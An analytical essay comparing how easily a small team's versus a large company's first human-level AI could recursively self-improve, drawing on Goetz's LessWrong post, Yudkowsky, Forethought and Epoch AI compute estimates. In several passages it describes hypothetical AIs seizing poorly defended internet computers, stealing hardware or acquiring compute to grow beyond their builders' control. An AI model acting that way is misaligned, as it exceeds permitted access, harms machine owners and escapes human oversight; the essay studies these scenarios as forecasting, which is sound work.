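# Whether a Large Organisation's First AI Would Have an Easier Path to Recursive Self-Improvement Than a Small One's

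## What is being asked, and what does one need to know to follow it?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. If the process speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time, the result is called an intelligence explosion, or "foom" in older texts. The usual questions are whether such an explosion could happen and how fast it would go. In *I know when the Singularity will occur*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Goetz (2013) asked the narrower question of whether the size of the organisation that builds the first AI of human ability matters.

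The question compares two imagined projects. In one, a few programmers have an AI that runs on a single desktop machine. In the other, a giant company has an AI that needs every server the company owns, say a million machines, each as fast as the desktop. Both AIs are about as capable as a person. Given a week's research to do, either would produce roughly what a competent human would. Which has the easier path to becoming much more capable than that? Only one AI can be the first, so the projects represent two ways the world might go, not rivals in a race.

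The answer affects how much warning there would be and who could act on it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists among the dangers of recursive self-improvement that AI capabilities could outpace both safety research and society's ability to respond. A company with a million servers has managers and lawyers, and the government knows where to find it, while a few programmers with a desktop may be the only people who know that anything has happened.

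### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument depends on repetition, which the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn.

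Good's argument starts with a machine that already outclasses every human designer. The two AIs in question are about as good as one person, and one ordinary person could not redesign an AI that took a team of specialists to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the intelligence explosion, called Good's starting point sufficient but "very far above what is necessary" when presenting his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). It is an open question how much less would be enough, and how a human-level AI would cover the remaining distance.

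Good suspected that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human attainments, but that if anyone could do it, then probably "at double the cost" the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence. If the extra money goes on hardware, the desktop project has to buy only a second desktop, while a company whose AI already fills all of its million servers has to find a million more.

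An AI could find the first step of self-improvement easy without setting off an intelligence explosion. Forethought uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Its earlier paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives a test for telling these cases from explosions. If doubling the inputs to AI research more than doubles the output, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the output, automation brings a burst of progress that then slows down.

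### Compute, efficiency and effective labour

Comparing the two projects takes three quantities. Compute is computing power, counted in operations or in chips of a given speed; for present purposes it is convenient to count it in desktops. Efficiency is how much useful thinking an AI gets from a unit of compute, and better algorithms raise it. Effective labour is the amount of thinking an AI system can do in a given time. Forethought writes the relation between them as a product, with L for labour, C for compute and A for efficiency:

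L = C × A

Both AIs do the work of one person, so L is 1 for both. The desktop project has C = 1, so its efficiency is one person's work per machine. The company has C = 1,000,000, so its efficiency is one millionth of that.

| Project | Compute (desktops) | Efficiency (persons' work per desktop) | Effective labour (persons' work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

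This result follows from arithmetic alone. If two products are equal and one factor is a million times larger in the first product, the other factor must be a million times smaller. The programmers with the desktop must therefore have found algorithms a million times better than the company's. The comparison assumes that they have, though whether a small group could plausibly do so is a serious question.

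The company's AI is described as about as able as one person. This makes it different from the desktop AI running on a million machines, which would do the work of a million people.

Effective labour measures how much thinking is done, but not how clever it is. A million persons' worth might be a million ordinary researchers, or a thousand researchers who each think a thousand times faster than a human. Salamon (2011) pointed to both possibilities, since people can copy software or move it to faster hardware. The compute might instead go into one larger mind, which could be worth much more than many small ones. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) remarked that four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He also allowed that extra compute might bring poor returns. He guessed that for an AI whose methods lay somewhere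 between brute-force search and human thought, 10,000 times the compute might make it only ten times faster at improving things.

Forethought has reservations about models that use this equation. Twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Growth in L is also, strictly speaking, an "efficiency explosion", since A measures how efficiently the AI thinks. Forethought treats this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI could also research ways to make itself more intelligent. The equation is sound for comparing two AIs of equal ability, but less reliable for estimating what either could do with a million times as much effective labour.

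### Two ways to gain

Effective labour is the product of two factors, so an AI can raise it by increasing either one. Resource acquisition means becoming more capable by running on more compute. Resource reduction means changing an AI so that it does the same work with less compute.

An AI can become more capable by reducing the hardware it needs. Suppose the company's AI runs on a million servers and finds a way to do the same work on half of them. A second copy can then run on the other half million. This doubles effective labour, just as buying another million servers would have done with the algorithms unchanged.

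Good discussed both reduction and acquisition in an essay published before his better-known paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Making the machine more economical is reduction, and making it larger is acquisition. He also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

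The fullest early account of resource acquisition is in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, which calls it a "resource bonanza". An AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It might then read the code of operating systems and routers, find weaknesses, and take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or it might legally earn enough money to rent a bigger cloud. Either way, at first it has more compute but is no more efficient than before.

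Once the AI has the new hardware, every later improvement to its code applies to all of it. In the equation, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.01 × C × A to effective labour, so if C is 10,000 times larger, the same gain adds 10,000 times as much. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from subcritical to supercritical when someone adds more uranium, with no change in how each atom behaves. He thought more hardware could trigger rapid improvement in an AI that was already improving slowly, but didn't think it would be enough for one that was merely stupid. Goetz claims that this increase in hardware is available to the desktop AI but mostly unavailable to the company's.

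How open the path is depends on headroom, the factor by which an AI's compute could grow before reaching the limit of what exists or can be obtained. If C_max is the most compute either AI could ever get, an AI's headroom is C_max divided by the compute it already uses. If C_max were, for illustration, a hundred million desktops' worth, the desktop AI would have a headroom of a hundred million, and the company's AI, which already uses a million desktops' worth, would have a headroom of a hundred. A different C_max would change both numbers, but the desktop AI's headroom would still be a million times the company AI's.

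That holds only if both AIs could reach the same maximum, which is a large assumption. A company can sign contracts, borrow money and put up buildings, but a program on somebody's desktop cannot do so openly. The maximum also depends on the time allowed. Forethought estimates that new chip factories take years to build and that producing a stock of new chips takes many months, so over a few weeks the limit is the machines already installed.

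### Training, running and the hardware overhang

Training a present-day AI model takes a great deal of compute, but it only has to be done once. Running a copy of the finished model takes much less. In the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated that if a language model reached human level, the hardware that trained it could run a million or more copies of it at once.

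This matters a great deal for the imagined company, whose AI is assumed to need a million servers just to run. If training instead took all million servers and running took only one, the company could start a million copies on machines it already owned the day training ended. Its AI would be as efficient to run as the desktop AI, and would have a headroom of a million without anyone buying or stealing more chips.

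A hardware overhang exists when much more compute is available than a newly built AI needs, so the AI can be scaled up or copied at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, also describes the opposite situation, in which the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare. The desktop project fits the first situation, and the company's AI, as first described, fits the second.

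The phrase goes back at least to late 2008, when Yudkowsky used it in a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that people owned very fast computers without knowing how to make them think, and that whoever worked out how would set off a sudden advance. Two years later, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the idea into an argument about timing. AI's more confident forecasters commonly held that once computers as powerful as the brain became cheap, the software would follow within a few decades. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if software were instead what held AI back. They concluded, as Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early take-off would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

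*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) gives a later and plainer version of the reasoning. Muehlhauser and Bostrom supposed that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". The longer programmers take to develop the algorithms, the more cheap hardware is available when they succeed. AIs could then spread across it by copying until they outnumbered people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Muehlhauser and Bostrom rightly listed this separately from recursive self-improvement, because none of it requires the AI to improve its own design. However, a hardware overhang can also supply the labour for the research that comes afterwards.

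Researchers now use the term in several ways, according to the LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"*. The post proposes that if people must keep the term, it should refer to how quickly the largest training runs could be scaled up. AI Impacts' definition, which concerns running AI systems rather than training them, is the one that fits the two projects.

Shulman and Sandberg compared an early first AI with a late one. Goetz keeps the date fixed and changes the builder. With the same machines in the world, the desktop AI could have an enormous overhang and the company's AI hardly any, because an overhang depends on both how much compute exists and how much of it the new AI already needs.

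## Why might a large organisation's AI have the harder path?

### An early AI and a late one

Three years before Goetz's post, Shulman and Sandberg explained why an AI that uses all of its builders' computing power might improve slowly. They presented the idea in Munich in October 2010, and Sandberg published a summary the next day in *Why early singularities are softer*.

Shulman and Sandberg noted that since 1970 computers had become about a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not grown on anything like that scale. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often brought larger jumps. They suspected a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps have to come one after another however many people are available. AI needs new algorithms, which come from rare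 insights and slow experiments. They thought ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working for ten.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on what held AI back until that point. If the software is easy to write, researchers will have a working AI almost as soon as any machine is powerful enough to run it, and that machine will be one of the largest in the world. Sandberg's examples were Google's servers and some future counterpart of Sequoia, a planned American supercomputer. The builders will have spent about as much as they can afford, so they will have little computing power left for a second copy. The AI will have to wait for new hardware, and at first the explosion will go no faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

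If software comes late, there will already be a hardware overhang when someone finds the algorithms, so the intelligence explosion will be sharp. An optimist about AI software should therefore expect the explosion to come earlier but start more gently than a pessimist should. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

How much computing power researchers can afford depends on who they are. The programmers with one desktop may have reached the limit of their budget, just as the company has, but they are still far from the limit of the world's supply.

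*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) came closer to comparing two such projects. It considered a first human-level AI that needs a supercomputer and one that needs much less hardware. With a massive effort, people could perhaps build hundreds more supercomputers, but not a million within a couple of years, so an AI that needed one would be slow to multiply. Loosemore and Goertzel imagined that such an AI, in the hands of slow-moving owners, might take five years to double its intelligence, while an AI on ordinary hardware might take two months. They did not think the need for a supercomputer would prevent an explosion, because hardware would become cheaper, the AIs would help to design it, and the early slowdown would fade.

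### Goetz's post

*I know when the Singularity will occur* appeared on 6 September 2013 with a title that is mostly a joke. Goetz wrote that if an AI improved itself into a superintelligence in the next thirty years, it would do so between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, because Google would build it and run it when the company's servers were least busy. He estimated that this prediction contained 2.3 bits of information. A reader pointed out that this implied slightly more than 100% confidence, since narrowing a day to five hours gives log₂(24/5), or 2.26 bits.

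The post was poorly received, with a score of −16 and 28 comments in LessWrong's archive. A commenter who wrote software at Google objected that the servers are busy at night with jobs such as processing logs, and that a team building an AI would have its own machines at all hours. Others disliked the post's confident tone or thought it belonged in the site's less formal Discussion section, where it ended up.

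In a passage marked as an addition, Goetz said he did not really believe all that. He did believe that Google was more likely to build the first AI than any other organisation one could name. He may still have thought Google unlikely to do it, and he would not give a probability when a commenter asked for one. He also stood by a more general claim, that anyone forecasting the speed of an intelligence explosion has to take the size of the first AI into account. Few commenters discussed this claim, so the low score is weak evidence about its merits.

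Without Google and the small hours, the argument runs as follows.

1. Builders test an AI as soon as their machines can just run it, so the first one that works will need most of the computing power they have.
2. The first success is about as able as a person, whoever builds it.
3. Its builders have already made its algorithms as efficient as they can. To improve them further, the AI would need more ability than the best of those builders, and it has less.
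4. Adding machines takes no such ability.
5. An AI built for a small computer can add many orders of magnitude of compute. One built for Google's data centres can add only "one or two", because Google already owns a noticeable share of the world's computers.

The small AI can therefore become more capable first and redesign itself once it is clever enough, while the large AI has to start with the redesign. Goetz concluded that the large AI would have to scale itself down a great deal just to reach the small AI's starting position.

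He expects the first success to be at about human level because people will try to build AI before they are able to. They will fail many times, and the first success will be only slightly better than the last failure. This assumes that builders move in small steps. If each attempt used ten times the resources of the one before, the first success might be well above human level. The idea that a working AI would take up all of its builders' hardware is also out of date, since developers now need most of that hardware for training, not for running a copy.

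The argument still depends on the two AIs being equally able. The programmer from Google thought that anyone afraid of a small AI taking over the world's computers should be even more afraid of an AI that starts out with a large share of them. Goetz replied that the large AI is already using its share to reach human level, so it is no cleverer than the small AI and has much less room to grow, though he granted that its intelligence explosion might come earlier.

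### Ten million machines

Suppose the world has as much compute as ten million desktops, and each AI takes all of it in a separate scenario.

| | Small AI | Large AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start (desktops) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Efficiency (persons' work per desktop) | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Effective labour at the start (persons' work) | 1 | 1 |
| Headroom | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Effective labour after taking everything (persons' work) | 10,000,000 | 10 |

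Both AIs began as the equal of one person. The small one now does the work of ten million people, and the large one does the work of ten. Loosemore and Goertzel were mainly interested in an explosion that took AI from the human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level. If effective labour is the measure, the small AI passes this mark on hardware alone, while the large AI needs at least another factor of ten from better algorithms.

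The table assumes that ten million machines do ten million times as much useful thinking as one, but the returns might be much lower. Yudkowsky guesses in *Hard Takeoff* that 10,000 times the compute gives a tenfold gain. If that holds generally, effective labour grows with the fourth root of compute. The small AI's ten-million-fold gain in compute then multiplies its effective labour by about 56, while the large AI's tenfold gain multiplies its effective labour by about 1.8. The small AI's gain is still larger, but by a factor of about thirty instead of a million.

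The small organisation's AI ends up ahead under almost any rule, because both AIs eventually have the same machines and the small one has better algorithms. The exception would be if its program were so closely fitted to one desktop that it couldn't use a second, while the large organisation's program was designed to run across a million servers. Even then, people could run a separate copy on each machine, although ten million separate copies might be much less useful than one large mind.

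### How able must an AI be to improve itself?

Goetz's weakest premise is that an AI has to be cleverer than its designers to improve its own algorithms. He reasons that the designers did the best they could, so only a better designer could do more. But designers usually stop when they have something that works, or when the money runs out. With another two years, the same people would probably write a more efficient program without having become any cleverer. So an AI needs enough ability and time to do that kind of work.

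That reduces the ability required, but perhaps not enough for the AI in the post, which Goetz expected to be at most as intelligent as the average human. Most people could not do useful research on AI algorithms. Loosemore and Goertzel pointed out that an AI might be capable enough to work as a household servant but not in an AI laboratory. They dated the start of an explosion from when a sufficiently qualified AI starts work at the laboratory. Until then, progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans can think.

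Many attempts might make up for mediocre ability. Yudkowsky argued this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using natural selection as his example. Natural selection produced human brains without foresight or understanding, after a search through something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far more cleverly. An AI could fall in between, with less insight than a computer scientist but many more attempts. It could also use each improvement immediately to search for the next, which natural selection could not do.

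Yudkowsky also gave the opposite case. Mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI below some level of ability might be just as useless at modifying AIs, however much compute a project could afford. Human scientists would then have to keep improving it until it could do computer science. Yudkowsky thought that, if an intelligence explosion is possible at all, an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann could certainly achieve one if it could think faster and along more lines at once than any previous designer. His median guess was that an explosion would require significantly less than that, but much more than an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. This range is enormous, and he based it mostly on ignorance.

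A 1999 chess game provides some evidence about how much numbers help. The champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong players coordinated and advised them. According to Yudkowsky, the team played at a far higher level than its best individual members, though Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's public discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably. The team also couldn't give every member the skills of its best player, which would be easy for copies of an AI. It seems reasonable to conclude that many ordinary minds can together do better than any of them could alone, but by much less than one would expect from their numbers.

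The objection that many average copies might be enough corrects Goetz's premise but helps the large AI very little. Even if numbers do make up for ability, the large AI in the example can run only ten copies of itself, while the small AI can run ten million. The large AI's copies never tire, but the estimate that each does one person's work already accounts for that. Ten people of average ability would add little to a company that employs the specialists who designed the AI.

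A better reason to doubt the premise is that the specialists who built the AI can keep reducing the computing power it needs, even if the AI isn't exceptionally intelligent. Goetz wrote that an AI with no more machines to take over would have to "foom on raw intelligence", apparently assuming that its builders would stop improving it once it worked.

By 2026 there was direct evidence of AI and its designers doing this work together. In September of that year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how much of the work AI was doing in each category, and a separate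 Claude model graded it. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

These figures count against the claim that an AI must surpass its best designers before it can help to redesign AI. They do not show that an AI of average human ability would be enough, because Claude knows far more than the average person, writes code far faster, and had some of the world's best designers supervising it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that an AI designing and developing its own successor unaided has not happened yet and is not inevitable. It is also still unclear how well self-improving systems can raise the efficiency of frontier AI research,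 according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that models improve by training on their own output where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but that the method works less well elsewhere. People can check fairly well whether a program still passes its tests on half the hardware. For an AI of modest ability, reducing its need for compute may therefore be one of the easier kinds of self-improvement, although tests never cover everything a general intelligence can do.

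### Starting from a chimpanzee

Goetz thought the easier and more likely path began with someone building an AI only as clever as a chimpanzee. The AI then takes, or people give it, orders of magnitude more compute. It becomes cleverer through brute force, and only then redesigns itself.

This version avoids the dispute over ability. Nobody supposes that a chimpanzee could rewrite its own program, so the AI would almost certainly have to grow before it could redesign itself. But the argument now depends on two premises that the human-level version did not need.

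The first concerns how the AI gets its machines. A human-level program might earn money and rent servers, or break into them. A program with the mind of a chimpanzee could do neither, so somebody would have to give it the machines. Yudkowsky described how a careless group that owns a great deal of hardware might see promising early results and give the AI 100,000 times the compute it had before. Only a large organisation could do that. If it keeps its prototypes small, it has the easy path, while programmers with one desktop have to find someone to give them hardware. In this version, the ease of the path depends on how much of its owner's hardware the AI already uses, and a large organisation can choose to use very little.

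The argument also depends on extra compute producing a better mind. If the AI were already at human level, a million copies would be a million workers, which might be enough, but a million copies of a chimpanzee would be no closer to doing computer science than one. Humans have better mental algorithms than chimpanzees as well as larger brains, so Yudkowsky concluded that very little can be inferred from the comparison about how much a larger brain would gain with the algorithms unchanged. Von Neumann's abilities did not seem to require a brain even twice the normal size. Modern AI models do become more capable when developers train them on more compute, but that training produces a new model, whereas in Goetz's story an existing program gets cleverer because it has more machines to run on.

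If both premises hold, the difference between a small AI and a large one is even greater. A chimpanzee-level AI that already fills a company's data centres and can grow only tenfold might never become much more capable than a chimpanzee. Its builders would have to make nearly all the improvements themselves.

### Some delay, or a long one

Goetz made a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that the large AI's intelligence explosion comes later by however long it takes to scale the AI down. The strong claim is that scaling down takes a long time, because reducing an AI's need for compute is far harder than getting more machines. His critic from Google disputed the comparison, but Goetz held that the weak claim was true either way. If the large AI must first turn itself into the equivalent of the small one and then do everything the small one does, its path is longer by the first stage,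 however easy that stage is.

This is incorrect because the large AI would still have its million machines once it had become as efficient as the small one, so it would not be in what Goetz called "exactly the same starting position". In the example, the large AI does the work of ten people on its original servers once it is ten times as efficient as it was, and the work of a thousand once it is a thousand times as efficient. By the time it matches the small AI's efficiency, it does the work of a million people, whereas the small AI started with one machine and did the work of one.

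The two paths in fact meet at a later point, where the AI has a million machines and each does one person's work. The small AI gets there by multiplying its compute by a million, and the large AI by multiplying its efficiency by a million. From then on they are in the same position, with room to grow another tenfold. Let T_acquire be the time the small AI takes to obtain a million machines, and T_reduce the time the large AI takes to become a million times more efficient. Counting from the day each AI first works:

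delay of the large AI = T_reduce − T_acquire

If reduction takes ten years and acquisition takes one, the large AI is nine years behind, and if the times are reversed, it is nine years ahead. The weak claim is therefore true only if reduction takes longer than acquisition, and the strong claim only if it takes much longer. The programmer from Google conceded that a large AI could explode more slowly than a small one if reduction was harder than acquisition, and was right to insist on that condition.

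A factor of a million is about twenty doublings. The large AI, or the people who built it, must find algorithmic improvements that together double its efficiency twenty times, and finding one improvement does not guarantee that another exists. The small AI must double its hardware twenty times, which requires obtaining a million machines but no new ideas about intelligence.

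## How much more computing power could each AI get?

Ten million desktops was an invented number. Better numbers now exist, most of them from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing power the world has, who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a graphics card that Nvidia makes for data centres, and Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can do per second at full speed. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100. One H100 is a reasonable modern stand-in for Goetz's desktop.

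### The world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installing chips takes weeks or months, so fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But the owners do not keep all these chips for building AI models. About half of Google's go to its cloud business, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate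 central estimates of use for December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about a million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI.

Goetz assumed that the first working AI would need most of its builders' computing power. Under the same assumption, the table compares several possible starting points with the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The largest data centre at the time, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 by Epoch AI's count.

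| What the first AI fills | H100-equivalents | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 12–16 million |
| The largest data centre | 470,000 | 26–34 |
| Everything Anthropic uses | 1,190,000 | 10–13 |
| Everything OpenAI uses | 1,743,000 | 7–9 |
| Everything Google owns and has running | about 4,000,000 | about 4 |

OpenAI's headroom could be anywhere from about 5 to 13, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the company's compute is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

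In *I know when the Singularity will occur*, Goetz guessed that the large AI would start with computing power within one or two orders of magnitude of all the computers on Earth, and that the small one could take a million times more than it began with. His first guess slightly overestimated the large AI's room to grow, since an AI that needed everything OpenAI uses would probably have less than one order of magnitude left. His second guess was too low by a factor of ten or more. The small AI's room to grow is about 1.7 million times the large AI's, close to the million he had in mind.

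Goetz was partly lucky. He was counting ordinary servers, and thought Google might own less than 1% of the world's processing power. Since then AI work has moved to specialised chips, and a few companies have bought most of them. He also wrote that graphics cards capable of a trillion operations per second could change his scenario completely within ten years if they became widespread. Such cards did become widespread, and an ordinary gaming card is now many times faster. Epoch AI's totals cover the chips that companies buy for AI, so they leave out the world's gaming cards and laptops. These raise the limit for both AIs by the same factor, provided that an AI can use machines scattered across millions of homes.

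Both headrooms change with time. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth that year. This would bring the headroom of an AI on one H100 to around 40 million by the end of 2026. The leading companies' compute has been growing faster, and OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. An AI that needed all of that 80% would have a headroom of 1.25. If this trend continues, the small AI's advantage in headroom will keep increasing.

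Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to how well a chip runs AI models. In one year, the world's compute grew 2.6-fold while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips run AI models better than their peak speed suggests, so an AI that moved from old chips to new ones would gain more than the table implies, whether it started large or small.

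### The machines left over from training

Once training ends, a company can use the same machines to run copies of the model. Goetz's argument does not include this computing power, which is easy to estimate.

A language model contains N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the computer multiplies once by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training begins with the same calculation and then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. Each token of training text therefore costs about 6N operations, and D tokens cost 6ND. Dividing one by the other gives the number of tokens the finished model could produce with the compute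 that trained it:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model makes no difference here, because a larger model takes more computing power to run, but it also took proportionally more to train, so its builders have more machines.

Suppose training used 10 trillion tokens and took 100 days. In another 100 days, the same machines could produce 30 trillion tokens. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so they would produce about 3.5 million tokens per second. If each copy thinks at 10 tokens per second, a little faster than people read, the machines could run about 350,000 copies at once.

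The estimate is rough. Chips usually spend more of their time waiting for data when running a model than when training one, and long documents add costs that the 2N rule leaves out. Developers also now use much of their training compute to let models practise on problems, which does not fit the formula well. On the other hand, more training text would mean more copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a similar figure. It estimates that anyone with enough compute to train a leading model in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years as models and training runs grew.

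Past training runs give some idea of how much hardware one copy needs. The largest that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model from the company now called SpaceXAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but developers have published little about their more recent models. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. That many H100s would provide only about 1% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

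If those 145,000 cards can run 350,000 copies, each copy needs less than half of one card's processing power. Running even one copy might need more cards than that, because the whole model has to fit in memory. A training run of that size on 10 trillion tokens would imply a model of about 8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 100 H100s. The smallest working installation would then be about 100 cards, which could run about 250 copies at once.

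A company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would therefore have an AI that ran on a hundred of them, and room for about four million copies before it had to buy or rent anything. It could then look outside the company for the remaining factor of seven to nine. The programmers with one card have no reserve beyond the machines they used for training. If they rented those, they can keep them only while they keep paying.

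### What the copies are worth

Four million copies, or even 350,000, would be an enormous workforce if each did the work of a leading researcher. Forethought estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people in the world do research on AI software, and the vast majority of them do not work on the most advanced systems. It thinks millions of copies might produce as much as millions of top researchers, provided each copy thinks about as productively as a top researcher does.

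The first AI to match human experts might do so only by thinking for a very long time. Recent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better when they have more compute to do this. Forethought considers an AI that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts. If each needed a thousand seconds, the 350,000 copies would do the work of 350 experts.

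Goetz's picture of an AI that strains its builders' resources is therefore not entirely out of date. Builders who are desperate to reach human level will let a model think for as long as they can afford. If the AI had to think a thousand times longer than a person does, one expert's worth of work would take about 400 H100s, and OpenAI's fleet could do the work of about 4,000 experts instead of four million. That is still far from the literal case, in which the whole fleet does the work of one person because the AI has to think about four million times longer than a person does.

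Reasoning models also partly resolve a doubt about the chimpanzee version of the argument, that more machines might produce only more copies of the same mediocre mind. With more time to think, a model can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, without any new training. But nobody has shown that a model well below human ability could become a good AI researcher just by thinking longer.

Even if each copy is as good as an expert, the copies will duplicate some of one another's work. Economists often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to some power less than one. If the power were a half, 350,000 researchers would advance a field about 590 times as fast as one researcher. People differ in what they know and what they think worth trying, but copies of one model have had the same training, so many of them will probably have the same idea at the same time, or miss the same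 one. Copies do have some advantages over people, such as being able to pass on everything one of them has learnt in a form the others can use immediately. They also need chips for their experiments, which leaves fewer chips to run copies. These losses leave the small AI ahead but reduce its advantage, as poor returns on extra compute would.

### Why would the machines still be unused?

A more basic objection to counting all this headroom as an opportunity for a new AI is that its builders would probably have taken the easy gains before it reached human level. A project that uses very little hardware could buy a lot more for little money. If more hardware is useful and can partly replace good software, the builders would probably have bought it along the way. The same applies to other easy improvements. An AI that could read very fast would learn a great deal from the internet, but developers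 train their models on much of the internet long before the models reach human ability.

One could reply that extra hardware might be useless until the builders have the last crucial idea, and then suddenly become very useful. This is possible, but it replaces one unexplained jump with another. It also fits badly with the recent history of language models. Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a larger version of GPT-2, and the extra compute was useful well before either model was close to human ability.

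A second reply is that a human-level AI can earn money or steal computers, which a weaker one can't, and so get computing power that was out of its builders' reach. This works for a few people in a basement, but hardly for a government-funded project, which could already buy nearly anything its AI's earnings could buy.

The second reply supports Goetz. The programmers with one card don't use the world's other cards because they can't afford them, and that would stay true until their AI could do paid work. A rich organisation can afford more compute, so it will probably have bought as much as it thinks worth the price by the time its AI reaches human level.

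The reserve from training is an exception, because nobody can run copies of a model before it exists. But even there, a large company has had some of the gain earlier. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve models to customers and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI. When a new model is ready, it replaces a slightly weaker one that was already running on some of the company's machines. The company may also be able to run many more copies than before once it stops using its other machines for training. The small project's AI could go from one card to thousands without any earlier version having done so.

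### Buying and renting

The lowest estimate of what an AI or its owners would pay for more computing power comes from OpenAI's spending, which was reportedly $16 billion on rented compute in 2025. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during the year. If the average was about a million, each cost about $16,000 for the year, or a little under $2 an hour. Prices have since risen by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, so a large customer would now pay roughly $2 an hour or slightly more. A newcomer would probably pay more than that.

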